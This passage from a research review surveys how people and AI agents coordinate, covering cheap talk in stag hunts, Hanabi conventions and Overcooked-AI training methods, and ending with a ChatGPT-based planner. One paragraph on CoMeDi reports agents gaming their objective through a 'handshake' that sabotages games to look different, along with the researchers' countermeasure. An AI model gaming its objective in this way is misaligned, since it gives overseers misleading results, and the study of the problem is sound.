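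The table shows how often pairs coordinated, which in the stag hunts means both players took the risk. Most of the figures come from Ellingsen and Östling's summary.

| Experiment | No messages | One speaker | Both speak once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes, Cooper and colleagues (1989) | 48% | 95% | 55% |
| Stag hunt, Cooper and colleagues (1992) | 0% | 53% | about 90% |
| The same stag hunt, Clark and colleagues | 2% | not tested | 70% |
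| Stag hunt with Aumann's structure, Clark and colleagues | not given | not tested | 19% |
| Stag hunt with Aumann's structure, Charness | 16% | 86% | not tested |
| Stag hunt, Duffy and Feltovich | 61% | 84% | not tested |
| Stag hunt, Burton and colleagues | not given | 52% | 34% |

Messages helped in every experiment that has a baseline. In stag hunts, Cooper and colleagues found a large advantage for two speakers over one, while Burton and colleagues found the opposite, so it is still unclear which works better. The experiments differed in payoffs, participants and method of sending messages. When Charness used the payoffs of Clark and colleagues with one speaker and paper slips, the success rate rose to 84%, so the payoffs alone don't explain the low rate of 19%.

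Aumann's objection does not apply to Overcooked-AI, because the cooks share a score and so have no reason to lie about their plans. A cook who secretly plans to play safe would gain from misleading a partner only if the partner's resulting mistake earned the pair more points. The partner would then gain from it too, so playing safe together would not be an equilibrium. A cook can still be wrong about what it will do, or change its mind.

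### Reassurance, and teams of more than two

Ellingsen and Östling explain the effect of talk by assuming that people think only a few steps ahead. In their model, a level-0 player picks an action at random but is honest about which one. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is level-0, a level-2 player assumes everyone else is level-1, and so on. Level-0 players may exist only in other players' beliefs.

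In the stag hunt, a level-1 hunter who hears nothing expects B to choose by tossing a coin. The stag is then worth 4.5 points on average and the hares 7.5, so he hunts hares. If he hears "stag", he believes it and hunts the stag. A level-2 hunter who can speak expects this response, so he says "stag" and means it. Because level-1 hunters believe what they hear, higher-level hunters benefit from being honest, and neither has to work out an endless chain of expectations.

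The model also shows why talk may help even when one player has an obvious best action. In another game, the column player always does better by choosing H. The row player gets 11 points if both choose H, but nothing if she chooses H and the column player mistakenly does not. Her safe choice earns 10. A perfectly confident row player would choose H without any message, but many people would not risk 10 points to gain 1. Hearing the column player say "I'll choose H" helps because it reduces her doubt about his competence, which people often have about an unfamiliar partner.

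Larger teams are harder to coordinate. In a weak-link game, everyone chooses a level of effort, and the lowest choice determines what the whole group earns. According to Charness, small groups that stayed together learned to choose high effort without talking, while large groups failed to. In a review quoted by Ellingsen and Östling, Colin Camerer and Roberto Weber concluded that talk can solve the problem even for fairly large groups, but only if everyone sends a message and knows what the others sent. One silent member is enough to make the rest cautious, because their effort is wasted if that person does little.

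In the Battle of the Sexes, players coordinated more often after three rounds of messages than after one, which is limited but encouraging evidence that planning time helps. The evidence on assigning roles is stronger, since making one person the speaker raised coordination from 48% to 95%. But each message named a single action, and people who cook together have more to settle. One onion soup takes three trips for onions and one for a plate, which two cooks can divide in 16 ways before they consider the order. They can also change a plan while they work if they see it going wrong, which players in a one-shot game cannot do.

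### Agreements that strangers can reuse

People can rely on existing conventions instead of negotiating every time. In the card game bridge, partners can't see each other's hands and may exchange information only through bids from a fixed list. Many bids have an agreed meaning that has little to do with their literal one. In the widely used Stayman convention, if one partner opens with one no-trump, the other replies two clubs to ask whether the opener has four hearts or four spades, and the reply usually has nothing to do with clubs. Players publish whole systems of such agreements, so two strangers who know the same system can play together after naming it and discussing a few details.

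Hanabi players have done something similar. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the players build up each colour in order on the table. Everybody sees the others' cards but not their own. On a turn, a player can play a card, discard one or spend a token on a hint, which identifies every card of one colour or number in a partner's hand. A third wrongly played card ends the game. The community mentioned earlier, which plays on hanab.live, has a system of conventions for reading more into hints than they literally say.

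Fukushima and Puphal describe one of these conventions, the finesse. A player gives a hint about one card, and the partner responds by playing a different card from a position in the hand that the convention fixes in advance. A newcomer who hadn't studied the system would have little reason to play that card, because the hint wasn't about it.

### The convention gap

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, introduced the measure described earlier. For each card played, the researchers calculate the probability that it will fail, using only the rules, the hints and the cards that the player can see. The gap is the average of these probabilities minus the share of plays that really failed:

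Convention gap = (1/N) Σ p̂ᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ

Here N is the number of plays, p̂ᵢ is the calculated probability that play i fails, and yᵢ is 1 if it failed and 0 if it didn't.

In one of their examples, hints have told a player that a card is red or blue and that its number is 2, 3, 4 or 5. The other cards in the hand are newer, and no hint has said anything about them. The red pile has reached 1 and the blue pile has reached 3, so the card will succeed only if it is the red 2 or a blue 4. The deck contains two copies of each 2, 3 and 4 and one of each 5. Taking away the copies that the player can see leaves these:

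| Card | Copies it could be | Would it succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3, red 4 and red 5 | 3 (one of each) | No |
| Blue 2 | 1 | No |
| Blue 3 | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | No |

Three of the eight possible copies would succeed, so the probability of failure is five eighths, or 62.5%. If players made many such plays and failed only 12.5% of the time, the gap between the expected and actual failure rates would be 50 percentage points. Their partners must have been telling them more than "red or blue, from 2 to 5".

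Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap averages out to zero over many games if three conditions hold. First, the deck must be fairly shuffled. Second, the partner's choices must not depend on the hidden cards beyond the literal content of the partner's actions. Third, the player must rely only on what happened in the game, not on private chat or a glance at the cards. A partner who picks one of the player's cards at random and names its colour or number meets the second condition, but one who prefers to point out playable cards does not. In more than two million simulated plays that met all three conditions, the gap was −0.01 points.

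The researchers then compared people and AI agents:

| Who played the cards | Calculated failure rate | Actual failure rate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with an AI partner | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| AI agents with AI agents | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

The AI pairs were hand-written, rule-based agents. Their overall gap was near zero partly because 81.7% of the cards they played were certain to succeed on the literal evidence, and such plays have a gap of exactly zero no matter what the partner meant. On the remaining plays the gap was −3.5 points, compared with +45.2 for people playing with people, so the agents as a group were not getting anything useful from their partners' hints. However, the most interpretive of the trained agents mentioned earlier had a gap nearly as large as people's, which shows that AI agents can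 use such hints.

For people with AI partners, the gap between the literal risk of the cards they played and how often they failed depended heavily on which AI they had. The literal risk was similar with all three agents. With Outer, which gives informative hints without considering how the person will interpret them, people failed 34.4% of the time, and the gap was only 6.2 points. With Full and Intentional, which choose hints to prompt a particular action, people failed 14.4% and 17.6% of the time, and the gaps were 24.1 and 20.2 points. The difference also appeared among people who had played with more than one of the agents, so better players getting better partners does not fully explain it.

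When people played cards that no hint had pointed to, the plays failed 22.3% of the time with human partners, far below the 68.5% expected from the literal evidence. With AI partners, they failed 84.3% of the time, above the expected 72.2%. People may have been seeing messages in the agents' behaviour that weren't there, though weaker players and simple gambles could have the same effect.

A gap does not by itself prove that a convention exists. For example, in simulation, a partner who points out playable cards and a player who simply plays them produced a gap of up to 15.5 points. A larger gap also does not mean better play. Full had a gap of 16.9 points on its own cards and failed 15.4% of the time, while the more cautious Intentional and Outer had no gap and almost never failed.

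### Which conventions the players used

The follow-up by Fukushima and Puphal breaks the gap down by situation. For the most interpretive agents, the largest share of the gap came from cards they played immediately after a hint about their colour. A colour hint doesn't reveal the number, so such a play looks reckless. On the literal evidence, 41.1% of these plays should have failed, but only 0.8% did. The agents had in effect adopted the rule "if I name the colour, play the card". People had almost the same gap in this situation, at 40.9 points compared with the agents' 40.3.

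People used the finesse, while the agents hardly ever did. Fukushima and Puphal looked at 193 cards that people played without any hint about them, just after a colour hint about another card. Based on the literal content of the hints, 69.6% of these plays would be expected to fail, but only 5.7% did. This is better evidence of a particular convention than the overall gap, because the pattern matches a rule that the community writes down and teaches, and it appeared again in a separate collection of games from the same community.

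Fukushima and Puphal also tested what happens when the agents lose a convention. Blocking all immediate plays after a colour hint lowered the most interpretive agents' score of 24 by about 2 points, but many of the blocked cards were played one turn later. Forbidding these agents to play cards when they knew only the colour lowered their score by 5.8 points. When the eight situations that contributed most to the gap were blocked together, the score fell by 1.84 points, but the losses from blocking each one separately added up to only 0.77. The agents could work around one missing convention much more easily than several.

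### Talking to an AI partner first

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) tested whether talk also works with an AI. They had 234 people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with either the language model GPT-5.2 or another person. If both players cooperated, each got 30 points, and if both defected, each got 17. If only one defected, that player got 37 and the other got nothing. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing, so it lasted five rounds on average.

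Because the game repeats, promises can hold up here that were worthless in Charness's version. One well-known strategy, the grim trigger, is to cooperate until the partner defects and then defect for good. The table compares it with always defecting, using the average total over a whole game:

| | Partner uses the grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| You use the grim trigger | 150, 150 | 68, 105 |
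| You always defect | 105, 68 | 85, 85 |

If these are the only two strategies, the game is again Aumann's stag hunt, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Talk can help the players choose the better one, but a promise to cooperate is not self-signalling, because a player who plans to defect also wants the other to cooperate, which raises his own total from 85 to 105.

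Without chat, people cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds. One conversation of up to three minutes before each game raised this to 84%, and allowing a conversation before every round raised it only to 85%. Chat mainly changed people's behavior, because the AI already cooperated in the first round of at least 90% of games without it. In the first round, 50% to 65% of people cooperated without chat, compared with 85% to 93% when they could chat before every round. The sessions without chat took place at a different university from the other sessions with the AI, so differences between the two groups of students may account for some of the effect, but probably not the whole 35-point gap.

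People who could chat before every round cooperated about 8 points more with the AI than with another person. The difference was borderline statistically significant and was no longer clear in the last three games. The most common strategy seemed to be tit-for-tat (copying the partner's last move) with a person and unconditional cooperation with the AI. However, these strategies are hard to tell apart when almost everybody cooperates. People kept nearly all their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats to punish a defection.

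In pure coordination, nobody gains by breaking an agreement, so promises to resist temptation and threats of punishment have no role. People's willingness to act on what an AI told them does carry over, as does the finding that a single conversation was enough when the AI then behaved predictably. Two cooks need the conversation more in one respect, because neither the onions nor the plate is the friendly choice, and a well-meaning partner who says nothing still leaves the other cook guessing. GPT-5.2, by contrast, had an obvious friendly move and made it without being asked, so a person who simply trusted it would have done well.

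## Coordinating with people without a model fitted to human data

Players can agree on who does what by talking before the game, but most AI agents built for Overcooked-AI can't hold a conversation. They have to work with whichever partner they get, so their training partners need to prepare them for people. Researchers can record people playing and fit a model to the recordings, or they can try to create suitable training partners without human data.

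### The case for recording people

Carroll and colleagues began with the observation that a person's mistakes can help an agent playing against them but hurt an agent playing with them. In one of their examples, a competing agent plans for the worst and expects 3 points, but gets 7 when the person makes a mistake. A cooperating agent aims for the 8 points they can earn if both play well, but gets only 1 when the person makes a mistake. Self-play has produced agents that beat experts at Go, but this success may not carry over to games where the agent depends on the other player.

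To test this, the researchers collected about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and fitted human models by behaviour cloning. The models sometimes got stuck, for example by walking into each other, so the researchers made them take a random action after three steps in the same place. They then trained an agent that started in self-play and gradually switched to a human model as its partner.

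The researchers tested this agent with 60 people recruited online. Each person played all five kitchens with one type of agent, either this one, one trained in self-play, or one trained in a population whose members played each other. People scored higher on average with the agent trained on the human model. It did better than both alternatives in three kitchens and about as well as the better alternative in the other two.

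The advantage was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest this is because people adapt to an agent's habits, which the human model can't do. In the small Cramped Room kitchen, for example, the self-play agents always carried soup along the same route, even if someone was in the way, and people could learn to keep clear.

The human model was poor in Counter Circuit and in Forced Coordination, where one cook can reach the ingredients and the other the pots. The agent trained with it did less well in these kitchens. A human model therefore helps only as far as it resembles people, and each new kitchen may need new recordings.

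### An argument for leaving people out

Recording people is also expensive and can raise privacy concerns. The case for doing without it has four premises:

1. Self-play settles on one learned convention out of many that would work.
2. People will not share that convention.
3. A varied enough population of artificial partners includes behaviour close to people's.
4. An agent trained with that population can recognise what a new partner is doing and adapt in time.

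Each premise needs its own evidence. A population of partners could raise scores even if clashing conventions were not what held self-play back.

### Other-Play

Hanabi provides strong evidence that self-play settles on arbitrary conventions. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with the same self-play method, varying the random starting values and some details of the network. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with copies of themselves but only 2.52 with each other. In one pair, an agent named a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

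Hanabi's five colours all follow the same rules, so swapping red and blue throughout the game, including in the hints, would leave the game unchanged. Hu and colleagues call such a relabelling a symmetry, and the five colours can be relabelled in 120 ways. A convention that gives red a special meaning can fail with a partner from another training run, because that partner may have learned to give the same meaning to blue.

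Self-play looks for policies that maximize J(π¹, π²), the average score of the two players. Other-Play instead maximizes the average over all relabellings:

E_φ [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ]

Here φ is a relabelling chosen at random, and φ(π²) is the partner's policy after it. In practice, the training program gives each agent its own random colour scheme at the start of each game and then runs ordinary self-play. The agents can no longer rely on a private meaning for red, because the partner may see the same card as green.

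In the lever game, a relabelling can swap the nine 1-point levers with one another but never moves the 0.9-point lever, so Other-Play learns to choose the 0.9-point lever.

In Hanabi, Other-Play raised the average score between separately trained agents from 2.52 to 15.32 and hardly changed their scores when they played with copies of themselves. Training agents to also predict whether their own cards were playable raised the average to 17.65 without Other-Play, and to 22.07 with it. Much of the improvement can therefore come from teaching agents to rely on what the hints literally reveal.

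Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent trained with both additions and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. When two people played the same deck with different agents, the person paired with the Other-Play agent scored higher in 15 of 20 comparisons, tied in two and scored lower in three.

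The self-play agent in this test averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting values, not far below the 22.07 for the Other-Play method. But people scored 6.6 points less with it than with the Other-Play agent. Cross-play scores are a useful check, but agents with similar scores can differ greatly in how well they play with people.

Researchers must also supply Other-Play with the game's symmetries. A kitchen whose left and right halves mirror each other has one. Moving the serving point to one side removes it, though the cooks may still have to choose between walking clockwise and anticlockwise. If no relabelling leaves the game unchanged, Other-Play is the same as self-play.

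The theory behind Other-Play assumes that the partner's designer faced the same problem and could not rely on labels. Hu and colleagues prove that if both designers use Other-Play, neither can do better by switching to another training method. People, however, bring habits and associations to a game, and may treat one colour or one side of the kitchen as special even though the options are mathematically interchangeable.

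### Clashing conventions or unfamiliar positions?

Separately trained agents often fail when paired in Overcooked-AI too, but Gessler and colleagues argue that conventions are not the main cause. They illustrate this with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button controls two bulbs. The even-numbered bulb lights up if the animal is a cat, and the odd-numbered one if it is a dog. Bob sees which bulb is lit and guesses the animal.

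Bob can always guess correctly whichever button Alice presses, so they don't need to agree on one. But if Alice always presses the same button during training, Bob learns about only two bulbs and may guess wrong when a new Alice lights a different one. The researchers found that separately trained pairs failed this way, while a Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random guessed correctly with every partner.

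To find out how much of the problem in Overcooked-AI was of this kind, they trained ten agents in each of the original five kitchens. They then trained another ten with an extra procedure:

1. Every agent plays with every other agent, and the program saves every tenth position.
2. Each agent trains in self-play as usual, but starts each round from a randomly chosen saved position.
3. The program repeats both steps ten times, without increasing the total amount of training.

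Different agents never train together, so they cannot develop a convention by adjusting to each other. Each agent only practises continuing from positions that mismatched pairs reach. The table gives the average points agents score when paired with a copy of themselves and with the other agents in the same group.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play, with a copy | Ordinary self-play, with others | Extra positions, with a copy | Extra positions, with others |
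|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, ordinary self-play agents already did as well with strangers as with copies of themselves. In the other three kitchens, the extra positions greatly improved scores with strangers, and no pair failed completely.

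Gessler and colleagues describe the gap between scores with copies and scores with strangers as nearly closed, a description that fits Forced Coordination best. In Coordination Ring, where the cooks walk around a narrow loop, the gap fell only from 118 to 71 points, and in Counter Circuit it fell from 104 to 44. Part of the remaining gap in Coordination Ring comes from better play with copies, since some agents found a faster method. The agents scored 198 with strangers there, only 16 points below what ordinary self-play agents earned with copies.

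Unfamiliar positions and clashing conventions are also hard to separate. A partner whose convention is to walk around the ring in the other direction puts the agent in an unfamiliar position. By practising from that position, the agent can learn to continue in either direction. It can see which way its partner is going, so it often only has to follow. The experiment shows that different conventions need not ruin a game once agents have enough practice, but it doesn't show that the agents have no conventions.

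In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found such differences among agents that had each trained in self-play across many kitchens. In the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring, holding an onion and facing up, some policies preferred to go up and others to go right, which leads around the ring in opposite directions.

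In 2019, Carroll and colleagues had considered whether unfamiliar positions explained the self-play agents' trouble and thought it unlikely. One reason was that a planning program had the same trouble. It worked out a new joint plan after every move, so no position was unfamiliar to it, but its score still dropped sharply when it played with a human model. Much of the drop seemed to come from planning for a partner who would move as efficiently as possible. This is a third way to fail, in which the agent can plan from every position but wrongly predicts what its partner will do.

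Carroll and colleagues observed several cases in which people did not share the habits of self-play agents. In Asymmetric Advantages, the agents used only the top pot and waited there while people filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, they acted as if everyone would walk in one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

### Fictitious Co-Play

If self-play agents fail because they have met only themselves, a natural remedy is to give them more partners. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, did this with a method they called Fictitious Co-Play. It has two stages:

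1. Train 32 agents separately in self-play and keep three versions of each: one from before training, one that earns about half the final score, and the finished agent.
2. Freeze these 96 partners and train a new agent to score as well as possible with a partner drawn at random from them.

The second stage maximizes E_p [ J(π, π_p) ], the new agent's average score over the partners. Because the partners no longer learn, the new agent has to adapt to them. Its memory of the round so far lets it respond to what its partner has been doing. The separately trained agents supply different ways of playing, and the partly trained versions represent less skilled players.

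The unfinished versions mattered most. With a human model as its partner, an agent trained with both finished and unfinished agents helped deliver an average of 10.6 soups per round, compared with 4.7 for one trained only with finished agents. With untrained partners, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. Increasing the population from four self-play agents to 32 raised deliveries from 8.4 to 10.6, but increasing it to 128 raised them only to 10.8.

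These results fit Gessler and colleagues' explanation. An untrained cook has no convention worth learning, but it stands in doorways and leaves objects in odd places, so an agent training with it has to continue from many positions that two experts would rarely reach.

Strouse and colleagues then tested the agents with 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute rounds in the five original kitchens. People delivered more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with agents trained by self-play, in a population that learned together, or with a human model. They also preferred it as a partner, though their preference for it over the agent trained with a human model was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

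In kitchens with two pots, the Fictitious Co-Play agent used both almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. Participants noticed that some partners moved around them, while others got stuck until the participant moved away.

Strouse and colleagues' method was a major improvement on Carroll and colleagues' approach, but this result does not show that human data is useless. Strouse and colleagues had only five recorded games per kitchen, and they used half of that data to fit the human model that served as a training partner. They suggest combining varied partners with humanlike ones.

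### More varied populations

Separate training runs don't guarantee a varied population, because several agents may learn the same strategy. Maximum-entropy training, which Yu and colleagues describe as a variant of Fictitious Co-Play, adds a bonus for variety in the first stage. The bonus is based on entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a choice is. If half of the agents would go left from a given position and half would go right, the move of a randomly picked partner is hard to predict, so the bonus is larger than if all of them would go left. The second stage again trains one agent with the whole population.

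Two teams can make different moves while following the same strategy. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* gives the example of two pairs of cooks who divide the work in the same way but take different routes. A measure that compares actions counts the pairs as different, even though a cook from one could work with a cook from the other without trouble.

### Partners with other preferences

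A population can also lack a behavior that every skilled player avoids but a person might try. When Yu and colleagues tried Fictitious Co-Play in Distant Tomato, every partner in the population learned to make only onion soup. The final agent did too, and it spoiled people's tomato soups by adding onions.

Their solution, hidden-utility self-play, gives some training partners goals other than the score. A partner's private reward is a weighted sum of events in the game:

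R_w = w₁ × (first event) + w₂ × (second event) + ...

The events can include picking up an ingredient or delivering a soup. To give an example with made-up numbers, a partner that gains 5 points for each tomato it picks up and loses 5 for each onion would make tomato soup even when onion soup earned the team more.

The researchers draw many sets of weights at random. For each set, they train a pair in which one player maximizes the private reward and the other maximizes the real score. They count how often each event happens and remove players whose counts are too similar. They then train the final agent to maximize the real score with the remaining players, who often don't maximize it themselves.

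Yu and colleagues prove that, for any fixed policy, some private reward makes that policy a best choice, so in principle the method can represent any person whose behaviour does not adapt to their partner. But people do adapt, and in practice the method can represent only preferences that researchers can express with the events they list. The theorem also does not show which preferences are common.

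Agents trained this way scored higher than the alternatives in tests with human models, scripted partners and real people, and people rated them the most helpful. The advantage was largest with the scripted partners, whose preferences were deliberately unlike those in the training population.

### Conventions that do not fit together

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* defines variety by whether strategies work together. Its method, CoMeDi, builds up a set of conventions one at a time. Each new pair tries to score well with each other and badly with the most compatible convention already in the set. In simplified form, it maximizes:

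J(π_new, π_new) − α × max J(π_new, π_old)

Here α sets the importance of being different, and the maximum is over the conventions found so far. Suppose α is 1 and a new convention earns 200 points when both partners use it. Its value is 20 if it earns 180 when paired with an old convention, and 160 if it earns 40.

The new players can cheat at this objective. A cook might first put a plate in a strange place and wait for the partner to pick it up. If the partner does, the two cook normally. If not, the cook ruins the game to lower the score with the old convention. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, who developed CoMeDi, call such a signal a handshake. The handshake makes two pairs look incompatible even if they cook in the same way.

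To prevent this, they add rounds that start with a random mixture of moves from games with a new partner and games with an old one. The round then switches without warning to ordinary self-play, in which the players earn points for cooperating. A player can no longer conclude from a missing handshake that the partner belongs to an old convention, so a cook who sabotages the game risks losing points.

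The final agent learns to play well with copies of itself and to imitate the conventions in the set. In a user study in Overcooked, people scored higher with this agent than with agents based on self-play or on differences between actions, and they rated it more favourably. They also scored higher with it than human pairs did.

CoMeDi's measure depends on the score, which is an advantage over counting different moves. But a new convention is useful only if people might follow it. The paper's derivation multiplies the value of a convention by the probability of meeting it. Nobody knows that probability, so the method has to ignore it. A set could therefore contain many incompatible strategies that no person would use.

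Zhang and colleagues' comparison suggests that more varied partners don't always produce a better agent. They measured how differently the partners in a population act from the same position, with zero meaning no difference. Averaged over the five original kitchens, the scores were 0.429 for CoMeDi's population, 0.336 for the maximum-entropy population, 0.309 for the Fictitious Co-Play population and 0.299 for Zhang and colleagues' own. People earned the most points with the agent trained on this last population, the least varied of the four. That agent had other advantages, including training in many kitchens, so the comparison doesn't show that variety is unimportant. The most varied population may not be the one that best represents people.

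### Can an agent adapt in time?

Training with a population that includes humanlike partners helps little if the agent takes too long to recognise which kind of partner it has met. The original kitchens make this fairly easy, since each cook can see the other and the whole room. Gessler and colleagues made a harder test, OvercookedV2, in which cooks see only the area around them and must make a recipe chosen at random. They also added more ingredients and optional random starting positions.

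In its new coordination kitchens, only one cook can see the recipe, so the other has to find it out:

- **Grounded Coordination** has a button that displays the recipe for a while, but pressing it costs points.
- **Test-Time Protocol Formation** has no such button, but the cooks learn whether each delivery was correct. They can use this to work out a code, such as putting an onion on the counter to ask for onion soup.
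- **Demo Cook** has neither. The cook who knows the recipe has to show it by putting the right ingredient into the pot.

Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four methods and paired each agent with others trained by the same method. The average scores are often negative because wrong deliveries lose points.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Extra positions | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
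|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol Formation, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol Formation, wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

Self-play agents averaged between 145 and 194 points with copies of themselves in the first five of these kitchens, so the recipes were not too hard. The agents used arbitrary codes, such as placing a particular ingredient on the middle counter, that a new partner could not understand. Practice from more positions could not fix this, because a partner who sees an onion on the counter still cannot tell what it stands for. Fictitious Co-Play did best in four kitchens but still scored poorly, perhaps partly because the researchers used a small population.

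The wrong-delivery signal in the Test-Time kitchens resembles Lewis's precedent. Once a code has produced a correct soup, both cooks have a reason to use it again. No fixed code learned in advance will work with every stranger, so an agent has to learn from the early deliveries. None of the four methods did this well. All of these tests used artificial partners, so they do not show how people would manage.

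Zhang and colleagues studied adaptation with people in the original game. Carroll and colleagues had suggested training one agent in many kitchens to expose it to more varied situations. According to Zhang and colleagues, Jha and colleagues tried this in 2025 and found that even agents trained this way through self-play worked better with new people. Zhang and colleagues combined the idea with Fictitious Co-Play. They trained partners in randomly generated kitchens, kept early, middle and late versions of each, and trained a new agent with all of them.

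The new agent also had to predict the next position in the game. That position depends on what the partner does, so the task encourages the agent to keep track of its partner. Without this task, the agents did worse with each other.

In a separate foraging game with two goals, two players scored points only if they stood on the same goal. An agent trained in self-play on many maps did well on new maps with a familiar partner, but scored only about half as many points as the new method when both the map and the partner were new. The choice between goals resembles the lever game, and training on many maps does not teach a player which goal a stranger will choose.

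Zhang and colleagues then asked 73 people to play Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit in rounds of 200 time steps. Each person played with six kinds of agent, including Fictitious Co-Play, maximum-entropy training and CoMeDi. People scored highest with the new agent and rated it the most adaptable, although it had never trained in either kitchen. Most of the other agents had trained in the kitchens where they were tested.

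The researchers also looked for signs that the agent recognised its partners. A simple classifier could tell from the agent's internal memory whether an artificial partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and it became more accurate as the round went on. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the agent put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, apparently expecting help to fill it. With a less skilled partner, it usually took the onion to the other pot, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

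This is good evidence that an agent can adapt to a partner's skill within a round, but weaker evidence that it recognises particular conventions, because Zhang and colleagues found that its memory captured a partner's overall skill better than their specific intentions. When people played, the agent's estimate of their skill only loosely matched the experience they reported.

Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) combined a generative model of partners with adversarial training, which looks for partners the agent does badly with. Zhang and colleagues note that this method, like most, uses the same kitchens for training and for tests with new people. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues built agents that choose a whole task before choosing moves, reasoning that people also think about cooking in terms of tasks. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) trained agents with varied, imperfect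 partners and tested them with 40 people in one-minute rounds. Agents still generally scored lower with people than with other agents, which the paper attributes to differences in people's experience of Overcooked.

A higher score does not always mean that the agent adapted. In some kitchens, either cook can make soup alone, so a fast agent can score well while largely ignoring its partner. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) avoids this by choosing kitchens where a cook working alone cannot score well. The person may also do most of the adapting. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), human pairs improved from round to round as they developed a shared strategy, while people with an AI partner scored about the same throughout. Those people tended to deliver the soup and leave the onions to the AI. A division of labour can therefore emerge during play while the score stays steady, and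 the score cannot be used to tell who adjusted to whom.

### Three meanings of "without human data"

"Without a model fitted to human data" usually means that the agent and its training partners learned without recordings of people. Other-Play, Fictitious Co-Play, maximum-entropy training, hidden-utility self-play, CoMeDi and Zhang and colleagues' method all fit this description. Carroll and colleagues' agent doesn't, because it uses a human model.

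It can also mean that nobody used recordings to teach low-level skills, such as how to walk to an onion box and pick up an onion. In the methods above, the same training teaches an agent both which job to do and how to move, so the methods that train without recordings meet this standard too. The distinction matters when one program writes a plan and another carries it out, because such a system could use recordings to learn how to move yet have no model of how people divide the work.

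Under the strictest definition, researchers also use no human data to choose or test the agent. Strouse and colleagues did not meet this standard, because they used a model fitted to human games to compare versions of their agent before the main study. Hu and colleagues chose their Hanabi agent by its scores with other agents, but tested it with people.

| Method | Recordings of people in training? | Partners in tests |
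|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues' human-model agent | Yes | A second human model and 60 people |
| Other-Play | No | Other agents and 20 people |
| Fictitious Co-Play | No | Other agents, a human model and 114 people |
| Hidden-utility self-play | No | Human models, scripts and people |
| CoMeDi | No | People |
| Self-play with extra positions | No | Other agents only |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | No | Other agents, a human model and 73 people |

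Only a test with people can show whether an agent works with them, so leaving people out of testing would be a weakness. Testing with a model of people is easier, but agents chosen for their scores with the model may suit it better than they suit real players. When Guan and colleagues compare their language-model method with several of these agents, training without human recordings is therefore only part of what makes the comparison fair.

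A language model also complicates the label. Even if it needs no recordings of Overcooked games, it has learned from a vast amount of human-written text, including text about how to share work in a kitchen.

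## How a language model writes a plan for a person and an AI

Fictitious Co-Play and similar methods prepare an agent to watch its partner and work out what they are doing. With HAPLAN, the person instead explains beforehand, in ordinary language, how they want to share the cooking. ChatGPT then turns this explanation into one list of tasks for the person and another for the AI. Guan and colleagues presented HAPLAN in 2024 at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

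ChatGPT writes the plan over a series of sessions. It has no memory of earlier sessions, but the answer from each becomes part of the prompt for the next. The prompts also contain the person's request, the rules of the game, and the positions of the pots, ingredients, plates and serving point. Each prompt includes at least one similar problem with a worked answer for the model to imitate.

### Five steps from a request to a plan

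Most of the worked answers in the prompts use the same kitchen, which is nearly identical to Many Orders. It has pots at (1,2), (1,3) and (1,4), onions at (2,1) and (3,1), plates at (4,1) and (4,5), and a serving point at (5,2). Suppose the person asks the AI to make onion soup in the left pot and serve the soup from the middle pot.

In the first session, the model extracts the instruction by sorting the request under fixed headings for which soup to make, which pots the AI should fill, and which pots it should serve from. In this example, the soup is onion, and the AI should fill the left pot and serve from the left and middle pots. If the person asks for tomato soup and specifies nothing else, the model assigns the AI to fill and serve from every pot. If the person says that the AI should only prepare tomatoes, the model writes "Not mentioned" under serving.

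**Listing both cooks' tasks.** The model next replaces "the pot on the left" with (1,2) and "the middle pot" with (1,3). Three pots with two jobs each make six jobs. The AI gets the three that the person named, and the person gets the rest:

| Pot | Who fills it | Who serves from it |
|---|---|---|
| Left, (1,2) | AI | AI |
| Middle, (1,3) | Person | AI |
| Right, (1,4) | Person | Person |

The person gets whatever jobs are left over, and the model does not check whether the split is fair or efficient. A vague request can therefore produce a bad plan. When a person asked the AI to "join me in making onion soup" in a kitchen with one pot, the model gave the AI every job, and the person had to correct it.

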